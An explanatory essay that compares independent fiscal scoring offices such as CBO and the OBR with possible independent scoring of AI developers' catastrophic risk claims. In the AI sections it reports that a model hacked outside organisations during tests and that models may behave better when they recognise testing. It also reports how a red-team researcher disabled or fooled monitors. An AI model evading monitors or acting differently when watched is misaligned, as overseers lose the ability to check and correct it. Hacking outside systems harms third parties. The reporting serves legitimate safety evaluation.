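# Independent fiscal scoring offices as a model for scoring AI risk claims

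## What fiscal scoring offices are and why they exist

A fiscal scoring office is a public body that estimates, independently of the government, what a policy will cost or raise. The United States has the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the United Kingdom has the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and the Netherlands has the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, its Dutch initials). These offices exist because of a conflict of interest. Whoever proposes a policy usually also supplies the estimate others use to judge it, and wants that estimate to look favorable. A company has the same conflict when it sells an AI system and also reports how dangerous the system is.

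In June 2025 the US Congress was debating President Donald Trump's "one big beautiful bill", a package of tax cuts and immigration measures. Republican lawmakers argued that the bill would bring enough economic growth to be at least deficit-neutral in the long run. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that it would add about $2.4 trillion to federal deficits over ten years. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO's assumption of 1.8% long-term growth "absurd", as Freking reported in *What is the CBO* (2025). Nobody could prove either forecast right at the time, but members of Congress had a second estimate from people who gained nothing if the bill passed, and they could see and dispute one of the assumptions behind it.

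### Scores, baselines and conventions

A score is an independent office's published estimate of what a policy will cost or raise. The word is common in Washington, where, according to Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* (2026), estimates from the official "scorekeepers" play a central role in policy debate. Sarin's scorekeepers include the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of Congress whose staff estimate the effects of tax bills. CBO (2026) uses "scorekeepers" more narrowly, to mean the Budget Committees of Congress, which enforce the budget rules and which CBO only advises. CBO calls its formal score of a bill a "cost estimate", and the British term for a score is "costing".

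A score is the difference between a projection of what happens with a policy and a projection of what happens without it, called the baseline. Suppose a tax brings in $40 billion a year and a bill would halve the rate. If analysts expect the lower rate to bring in $24 billion, because people will do more of whatever the tax discouraged, the bill costs $16 billion a year. Now suppose that existing law already ends the tax next January. The baseline after that date is zero, so the same bill, which keeps the tax at half the rate, raises $24 billion a year, even though its text and taxpayers' behaviour are unchanged.

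Because choices of this kind matter so much, offices follow scoring conventions, which are agreed rules for calculating a score, such as which baseline to use or how many years to count. CBO's baseline covers ten years and generally assumes that current law stays in place. Some of its rules come from the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, and CBO developed others with the Budget Committees. Another convention concerns growth, the subject of Leavitt's complaint. A conventional estimate counts changes in people's behaviour but holds the size of the economy fixed, whereas a dynamic estimate also counts the policy's effect on the size of the economy.

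An office can therefore make its estimates independently without having much say over the rules. National Taxpayers Union (2024), an American taxpayers' group, traces many of the complaints about CBO's scores to rules set by Congress, and adds that lawmakers know how to draft bills to take advantage of them. Anyone copying the model has to decide who writes the rules as well as who makes the estimates.

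### How CBO, the OBR and the CPB came to do what they do

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. It wanted an alternative to executive branch figures, especially those from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, a former CBO director who has also worked twice in the White House describes OMB's job as a kind of advocacy, because its staff are there to carry out the President's agenda. The argument for CBO is that if the executive has its own budget analysts, Congress is entitled to an independent view.

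That origin explains most of how CBO operates. It works for the committees of Congress, serves both the majority and the minority party, and makes no policy recommendations. It must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, about a thousand estimates a year, and its staff also answer thousands of less formal requests while members are still drafting. At the House of Commons Treasury Committee's hearing *The OBR* (2026), former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf recalled that when congressional leaders of both parties asked him whether they could do something, he told them that of course they could, because the decision was theirs.

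The OBR is much younger. Britain's new coalition government formed it in May 2010, according to the Wikipedia article *Office for Budget Responsibility*, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. Yuan Yang, an MP on the Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry, has described the OBR's founding purpose as providing "accurate, independent and politically unbiased forecasts".

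The OBR does more than forecast. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) lists its duties: a five-year economic and fiscal forecast twice each financial year, a yearly assessment of whether the government is meeting its own fiscal rules, a yearly check on the accuracy of the OBR's past forecasts, and a yearly report on whether the public finances are sustainable. The Treasury writes the rules and the OBR measures the government against them. The main rule at present is that the current budget must be in surplus in 2029–30. The margin by which the OBR forecasts that the government will meet its rule is called headroom. It is a small difference between very large numbers, five years ahead, and it dominates British budget coverage.

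Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, told the same hearing that her old office has the broader mandate. The CPB forecasts the economy and the budget, but it also costs election manifestos for any party that asks. The parties must describe each measure in great detail, and the exercise takes months. She said Dutch people compare it to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by it and hardly ever wins. But she found that parties reached coalition agreements more easily after going through it. The CPB also publishes booklets called *Promising policies*, which use economic research to suggest measures a party might adopt and give the rough effect of each. It takes care to include measures that appeal to parties across the political spectrum.

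Neither van Geest nor Elmendorf thought the OBR should cost party manifestos. Van Geest had led an external review of the OBR, and the people it consulted in Britain feared that costing manifestos would make the office look partisan. Elmendorf objected that CBO scores policies written in legislative language, and campaign promises are rarely that clear. An analyst who fills in the missing details is already making policy, which makes the estimate harder to defend as objective.

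### Who makes the forecast, and who judges it

The offices differ in how many of the government's own calculations they take over. CBO takes over none, scoring single bills and publishing its own projections while OMB produces a separate economic forecast for the President. When the Treasury Committee asked Elmendorf how CBO kept its influence without writing the official forecast, he said he was not sure the United States has one. He thought people listen to CBO because of its fifty-year history of credible, though not always correct, forecasts. Many fiscal offices in other rich countries also publish alternatives to their governments' forecasts.

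The OBR, by contrast, writes the forecast that the government uses. The Treasury produces none of its own, as the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* explains, although the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, need not accept the OBR's. This is a rare arrangement. Drawing on Curtice, Smith and Stone's *The OBR* (2026), the Treasury Committee names only two other national bodies that share the responsibility, the CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau. (The Scottish Fiscal Commission does the same for the devolved government in Edinburgh.)

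Even this short list may be slightly too long. According to van Geest, the Dutch government has to use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but makes its own budget projection. The CPB publishes one too, and the two generally differ slightly. She thought this an easier position than the OBR's, because nobody could say that the government's budget figure was the CPB's. In Britain, when headroom runs short, the press tends to report that the OBR has left the chancellor no room, even though the OBR did not design the fiscal rule.

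Other offices comment on the government's finances without making their own forecasts. In the Netherlands, the CPB makes the forecast and the Council of State, an advisory body, judges it. Van Geest gave the example of a spending ceiling of 200 and a government heading for 202. The CPB reports the 202, and the Council of State declares whether the excess is inappropriate or understandable. In Britain a single office does both jobs, so the people who produce the forecast also announce whether the government has met its fiscal rules. A body that scored AI risk would have to choose between these arrangements. If it both estimated a danger and ruled on it, people who disliked the ruling would attack the estimate.

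These bodies are generally called fiscal councils, or independent fiscal institutions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency with a mandate to assess a government's fiscal plans and performance publicly and free of partisan influence. The functions it lists are costing new policies, helping to keep budget forecasts unbiased, supporting fiscal rules, and identifying sensible policy options. Every scoring office in this sense is therefore a fiscal council, but many fiscal councils never score a bill.

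*Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 fiscal councils in 52 countries and territories at the end of 2024, with two each in Belgium and the Netherlands. The number has more than tripled since the global financial crisis. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) reports a smaller increase, "more than doubling", because it measures from 2010. It adds that almost half of the countries with fiscal rules now have a council. Jamaica's commission began work in January 2025, too late for the count, and Montenegro and Poland were setting theirs up.

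To be counted among the 54, a council had to be operating and visible to the public, for instance through an up-to-date website. Alonso and colleagues record what the law provides in each country but not how far governments respect it, and they note that the councils' independence in practice varies a great deal.

Whether the councils do any good is harder to establish. Curtice and colleagues at the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, cite evidence that they lower government borrowing costs, and the IMF reports that strong fiscal rules and effective councils tend to go together. Both findings are consistent with the councils working, but they are also roughly what one would expect if careful governments were more inclined to set up councils. Van Geest makes the simplest argument for the councils, which is that governments left to themselves tend to be too optimistic about the future,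 and an outside forecaster is under less pressure to be.

### Risk claims, and whether anyone has proposed a CBO for AI

A risk claim is a developer's statement, in words or numbers, of how likely its system is to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. People compare AI risk assessment with fiscal scoring because the developer is in a similar position to a finance ministry. It knows the system best, earns money if the system goes on sale, and writes the assessment. Legislators are poorly placed to check it. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical matters, in the 1990s, and lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congress therefore depends on interested parties for advice on AI, much as it depended on the President's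 budget office for fiscal estimates before 1974. An AI risk score would be the counterpart of a fiscal score, an independent body's own estimate of the risk that a developer's claim describes.

Nobody seems to have proposed an office for scoring AI risk claims modelled on the CBO or the OBR, though there are similar proposals. For now, the case for one rests on an analogy between budgets and catastrophes, and each part of that analogy needs checking.

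*Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (De Minckwitz, 2025), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that state institutions are not keeping up with technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, its proposals include an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The new office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government is. It would not assess AI companies' claims, so it resembles the OBR mostly in its role as a watchdog.

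An American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of events such as a loss of control over an AI system, and would require developers to hand over information about their systems, PYMNTS reports. Developers could not deploy a model until it met the programme's criteria. CBO has never had this kind of licensing power.

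*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a scorer, though it does not mention fiscal offices. It starts from the point that AI companies do not bear the full cost a disaster would impose on society. It proposes that a government agency or its contractor build a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause.

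Abaluck is as careful about wording as CBO is about bill text. In his example, OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 to the general public through its API before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. Forecasters would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world, with access to the model as a necessary or substantial cause. A claim this specific can turn out true or false, unlike a promise that a system is safe.

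The forecasters are the weak point. In Abaluck's own analysis of public forecasting data, the best AI models now do about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. He would have superforecasters supplement the models until the models catch up. The system also can't build a record of accuracy on disasters that have almost never happened, so he would first test it on more common events, such as new models' release dates and benchmark scores, and security incidents that stop short of catastrophe.

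## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and who checks it

Abaluck's sample question specifies a model, a deadline, a death toll and a cause. Developers publish much less specific risk claims. They usually rate a risk in words such as "very low", or state whether a model has reached some level of dangerous ability, and seldom give a probability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes a long risk assessment every few months, and outsiders have reviewed several of them, so its claims are the easiest to examine.

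### Ratings in words

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually release a system card with each new model, reporting its tests and risks. In February 2026 Anthropic added a broader document, its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models together, including those it uses only internally, and takes its safeguards into account. The report covers four threats. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would make known types of chemical or biological weapon with Claude's help. It rated the risk from automated research, which could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power, "very low". It rated the risk that better-funded teams would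 make entirely new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

It is hard to tell how much risk these words describe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and doesn't adopt a legal definition with a specific threshold, such as the one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). One of the few numbers is in a footnote, which gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". The footnote gives no starting likelihood, so a reader can't turn the 50% into a probability.

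The ratings also depend on a baseline, as fiscal scores do. Anthropic considers both marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Anthropic's marginal risk would fall even though Claude had not changed.

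Anthropic has changed its sabotage risk rating once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. The February rating was almost identical, and the system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 still rated it "very low". On 14 August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

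Anthropic showed more of its reasoning in the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where it renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model, roughly, is one whose internal reasoning a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each of these:

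expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. It calls undetected severe, widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and think safeguards would fail to stop 40% of the harm. Another could take it to mean 0.1% and think they would miss 20%. Multiplying the two terms gives 2% for the first reader and 0.02% for the second, a hundredfold difference, though both readings are consistent with Anthropic's wording.

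The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's argument led to a rating of "very low" for the pathways it had analysed, but that the company chose "low" overall because it had become less certain. He agreed with the rating but disagreed with several of the premises. He most doubted that Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving badly. After an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations during tests, which nobody had noticed at the time.

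Anthropic gave investors a less reassuring account in its registration statement for a stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026. It acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The August assessment also has caveats, so the two documents don't contradict each other. But companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong when they sell shares, and a commercial reason to reassure customers and regulators when they describe their products. An office that scored risk claims would benefit from reading both documents.

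A rating can also be wrong because the safeguards it assumes were not running. Anthropic's February rating for known types of weapon relied partly on automatic filters that block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in August that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off. To find that, a reviewer would have had to check whether the company did what it said, as well as the logic of the February argument.

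### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. In September it concluded that the model had reached it. Claims like these look easier to check than ratings, because a model has either reached the threshold or it hasn't.

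In practice, the thresholds developers set are often vague. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons, and in November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The evidence, quoted from the system card in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, came from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken the teams 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5 in the same exercise. However, no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it.

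Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise, since it depends on whether the company's rate of progress is double what it would have been without AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

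Around the same time, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just under a doubling, and possibly as much as 3. He argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently claim to be below the line for Mythos 5.2. METR's figure was for a different, later internal model, which weakens his argument somewhat, though he thought the two models were reasonably close in ability.

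Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. Between February and August, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. In thezvi's reading, the new weapons threshold covers only models that could replace scarce human experts, not those that might help in other ways. CBO's rules, by contrast, don't come from the agency whose figures it checks. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

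### The argument over numbers

Researchers have been asking for numerical risk estimates for some time. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies define how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base decisions on directly, so they wanted companies to use them to set capability thresholds and base decisions on those thresholds. Abaluck's proposal goes further, because its probabilities would trigger regulation.

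The European Union comes closest to requiring an estimate. Its Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models asks the companies that sign it to model systemic risks and to estimate them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the four risks it names:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
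- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which a company can do without giving any numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The paper found that SB 53 and the safety commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 also call for risk assessment but largely leave the method open.

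Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, want to fill that gap with quantitative models. Their precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined them into an estimate for an accident that had never happened. The method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed, and it can hide its errors, so the method would need a lot of adaptation. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models. A scoring office fits that description, although they don't make the comparison.

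Mengesha and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and that official rankings by likelihood have failed before. Influenza headed the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments write a wide range of scenarios and ask which responses would help in most of them. A team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the University of Oxford tried this on 13 of 65 government capabilities and calls the results preliminary.

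This seems a good way to decide what a government should be ready for. It does not help much with deciding whether a company should release a particular model next month, because that decision depends on how likely the harm is. Without a numerical probability, the only estimate available is the word the company uses to describe the risk.

### Who checks now

Some checking happens inside the companies. Two Anthropic staff members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the 2025 pilot. The August assessment contains a review by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic might be training its models in ways that make its own tests less informative. Employees can also resign. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, did so in October 2026 and wrote that AI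 companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

Outside the companies, several bodies and laws cover different parts of the job:

| Checker | What it involves | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government tests for dangerous abilities, often before release | Tests the model |
| METR | Reviews of developers' risk assessments, plus its own tests of models and monitoring | Judges the developer's argument and rating |
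| Embedded evaluators, a pledge of September 2026 | Outsiders who work inside a developer | Could test models or review claims, depending on the terms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits compliance |
| California SB 813 | Private verifiers that the state would designate | Audits compliance |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | Regulates the auditors |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An outside auditor for companies that signed voluntarily | Audits internal controls |

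None of these checkers is responsible for publishing its own probability for a harm that a developer has rated. METR, a third-party evaluator, comes closest, and its reviews show what re-estimating a claim would involve.

In a review of Anthropic's February rating for automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the document's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. Like CBO, METR reached its own judgement from its own sources, though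 it expressed that judgement in Anthropic's terms.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Fiscal scorers have no real equivalent of this problem, because taxpayers change their behaviour in response to a tax but not to mislead CBO.

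METR has also tested safeguards directly. According to its progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming. A model does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

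These reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expect later reviews to follow different terms. METR's November review drew on much more of Anthropic's private data.

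Most reviews still happen because a company agrees to them. In the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises only to "work towards" regular public review by outsiders, thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August assessment but had not used it when the assessment came out.

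Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for legal requirements. In a late November essay, he suggested that legislation could require risk assessments for commercial models and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Critics doubt how far the company would go. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked earlier in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block models. Even mandatory testing would mostly establish what a model can do, and someone would still have to estimate from the results how much harm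 to expect.

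## How a fiscal office turns a policy into a number

CBO, the American office, makes its own estimate of a bill. The OBR, its British counterpart, challenges an estimate that a government department has already made and then decides whether to endorse it.

### A CBO cost estimate

The formal process begins when a full House or Senate committee approves a bill, except for appropriation bills, which set agencies' annual funding. For those, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the appropriation committees budget figures but no formal cost estimate. Analysts have often seen a bill's text before the committee votes. CBO keeps the preliminary estimates it gives committee staff confidential until the proposal becomes public, so that members can change it first. A published score may therefore be the last of several, and the sponsors may have already changed the bill in response to the earlier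 ones.

Analysts score the bill as written, ignoring what its sponsors say they meant and any amendments that might follow. When the wording is vague, they have to guess how a federal agency will carry it out. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill that told the Department of Education to study the physical condition of all public schools but did not specify a method. After talking to experts, CBO assumed that the department would combine existing information with a survey and inspections at a sample of schools, which would cost less than extensive site visits. Under another 2019 bill, the Indian Health Service thought it might have to offer significantly more care to Native Americans in detention centres. CBO concluded instead that the bill only clarified which clinics were responsible for these patients, and estimated no significant cost.

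The analysts then compare the bill with the baseline, so each estimate is the difference between two uncertain projections. A 2024 farm bill shows how much an estimate can depend on the baseline. Food assistance benefits in the United States follow the price of a standard basket of food, which the Department of Agriculture must re-evaluate every five years. CBO expected the 2027 and 2032 re-evaluations to make the basket more expensive. The bill would have limited increases to the rate of inflation, so most of its estimated savings came from preventing increases that CBO had only projected. If the re-evaluations left the cost of the basket unchanged, the limit would save nothing, even if CBO had interpreted the bill correctly.

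Next, analysts estimate how people will respond. Farmers may plant different crops under a new farm policy, and hospitals may provide more or less care when Medicare changes what it pays them. Sometimes analysts have little evidence. A 2020 bill would have given members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to make a payment that qualified them for an education benefit. With only limited information from federal agencies, CBO estimated that 75% would take part. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, CBO estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand it fully, partly or not at all, rather than trying to predict each state's choice.

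Other bills cost money only when something goes wrong. The Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have created a fund to reimburse communities for dealing with spills of hazardous materials. Such spills are rare and therefore hard to predict, but CBO used Department of Transportation records to estimate about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year. The worst spills could cost several times as much as a typical one.

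CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and generally publishes a single figure. Elmendorf, the former CBO director who spoke to the Treasury Committee, explains with Hubbard and Williams in *Dynamic Scoring* (2024) that Congress's procedural rules require one number. Analysts also have no ready-made range to publish, because they don't usually derive their estimates from probabilistic models.

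If a bill changes income, estate, excise or payroll taxes, the law requires CBO to use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). CBO estimates most other revenue itself, including customs duties and fines. For the large budget bill of 2022, JCT estimated the cost of clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the cost of clean energy grants. Tax provisions often affect one another, so JCT's estimate for each one can depend on the order in which it evaluates them. If a bill cuts tax rates and strengthens a minimum tax, the estimated cost of the rate cut is higher when JCT evaluates it before the minimum tax than after. The order doesn't change the bill's total, but politicians can selectively quote the estimates for individual provisions.

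Staff at several levels of CBO review the estimate and check that it is consistent with the agency's economic and budget projections. CBO then publishes it on its website. The law requires CBO to describe the basis of the estimate, so an opponent can see the analysts' assumptions as well as their conclusions.

### An OBR costing

In Britain the department responsible for a policy drafts the costing, which is HM Revenue and Customs for most taxes and the Department for Work and Pensions for benefits. Officials write a note setting out their main assumptions and the uncertainties, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) questions them about it. According to the OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast*, the office then states publicly whether it agrees that the figure is "reasonable and central", disagrees, or has had too little time or information to judge. If it disagreed, it would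 use its own figure in the forecast. This gives the department a good reason to reach agreement, because the forecast determines the government's headroom.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, shows how little time this process can take. On 18 September the OBR sent the chancellor a baseline forecast that excluded new measures. The Treasury sent a first package of policies a week later and its last decisions on 20 October, eight days before publication. In that time the OBR requested more information about, or changes to, many of the draft costings. Its three-member Budget Responsibility Committee also held dozens of meetings to challenge officials on the forecast as a whole. The committee reported that it had received all the information it requested and had come under no pressure to change its conclusions.

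The OBR declined to certify one costing because the government had made small changes to the policy after the deadline, leaving no time to check the result. The OBR had no concerns about the method. It used the government's figure and promised to revisit it at the next forecast. Three years earlier, the OBR (2023) had certified every costing at the Autumn Statement.

Several of the October costings include explicit adjustments for changes in behaviour. The government is raising a surcharge on banks' profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months, which the OBR expects to bring in £1.5 billion after subtracting £190 million because some banks will probably move profits abroad. An increase in the tax on savings income should raise about £0.6 billion a year, after a loss of around £0.2 billion as people make more use of tax-free accounts and similar shelters. For HMRC's plan to hire more compliance officers,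 the OBR instead allowed for the fact that extra officers tend to recover less each than existing ones, and for optimism about how quickly HMRC could recruit them and how well they would perform.

The OBR also checks whether the individual figures add up to a plausible total. Since the start of 2024, governments have announced around 65 measures to reduce the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. According to the costings, these will together narrow the gap by about £8 billion in 2029–30. But the gap has been broadly flat for some years, and the forecast depends on a significant and sustained fall. The OBR sees risks in both directions, because the gap fell faster in the early 2010s. Checking the total can reveal problems that are not visible in any single costing, such as every department being slightly too optimistic.

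### Which costings the OBR marked as highly uncertain

CBO describes uncertainty mostly in words, while the OBR also gives each costing an uncertainty rating. The OBR says it ranks the uncertainty in the data, the expected behaviour and the modelling, identifies which of these is the biggest concern, and then assigns an overall rating. Its *Policy costings* page describes the ratings as "subjective" and links to a database of them that goes back to 2014, so outsiders can compare them with what happened later.

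In October 2026 the OBR rated seven costings "high" and none "very high".

| Measure | Effect on the public finances in 2031–32 | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing overseas sovereign wealth and public pension funds | Raises £657m | HMRC lacks data on the funds' assets and tax, and they may restructure to avoid paying |
| Higher tax on property income | Raises £422m | Landlords may move properties into companies or fail to declare income |
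| More officers to verify benefit claims | Saves £329m | The savings depend on staff whom the government has yet to fund in full after 2028–29 |
| Recovering tax debts directly | Raises £323m | Taxpayers' responses and HMRC's delivery are hard to predict, and other measures target the same debts |
| Making more online marketplaces liable for VAT | Raises £264m | Taxpayers' responses and HMRC's delivery are hard to predict |
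| Compulsory electronic invoices | Raises £151m | Taxpayers' responses and HMRC's delivery are hard to predict |
| More generous company share options | Costs £141m | Nobody knows how many more people will take them up, or how fully they will use the higher limits |

The OBR can certify a costing with a high uncertainty rating, because the best central estimate available can still be a poor guide to what will happen. The rating also doesn't show how much money is at stake. Together the seven measures improve the public finances by about £1.7 billion in 2029–30, the year to which the main fiscal rule applies, and the government's headroom in that year is £15 billion. According to the OBR, a one-point change in interest rates would alter the government's debt interest bill by £16 billion, so the wider forecast is a much bigger source of doubt than the costings.

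### A disagreement about a duty

To see how this procedure affects an argument, suppose a government plans a duty of £1 per unit on a product that currently sells 1 billion units a year. The department expects the duty to reduce sales by 12%, and the scoring office expects a fall of 20%.

| | Fall in sales | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes what they buy | 0% | 1,000m | £1,000m |
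| Department's estimate | 12% | 880m | £880m |
| Scoring office's estimate | 20% | 800m | £800m |

The two estimates differ by £80 million a year. The department and the office agree on the rate, which products the duty covers, and how many units people would buy without it. The difference comes entirely from the assumed fall in sales, and each percentage point changes the estimate by £10 million. If both sides publish their assumptions, a minister who thinks £800 million is too low has to explain why sales would fall by less than 20%.

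Evidence can help in choosing between the department's assumption and the office's. Suppose the product costs £5 and sellers pass on the whole duty, so the price rises by 20%. The department is then assuming that each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 0.6%, and the office that it cuts them by 1%. Economists call this ratio the price elasticity of demand. They can estimate it from what happened after earlier price rises, or in other countries. A year after the duty starts, they can also use the sales figures to get a fair idea of which assumption was closer.

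Few real policies are this simple. For the tax on overseas sovereign funds, the OBR is unsure both how the funds will respond and how much there is to tax. The two sides could disagree on several assumptions at once, and might even reach the same total for different reasons. Publishing the assumptions still helps, but they have more to work through before they reach a single number.

### What conventional estimates leave out

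Both figures for the duty are conventional estimates, so they hold the size of the economy fixed. If the duty put some of the industry's workers out of a job, the estimates would not include the income tax the government lost as a result.

CBO and JCT make a similar distinction. They count changes in who claims a benefit or how people use tax deductions, but leave out anything that would change the overall economy, such as people working more, saving less or becoming more productive. Elmendorf and colleagues observe that this looks odd to economists. A more generous benefit might lead someone both to claim it and to work fewer hours, but a conventional estimate includes only the claim, even though the same person made both decisions for the same reason.

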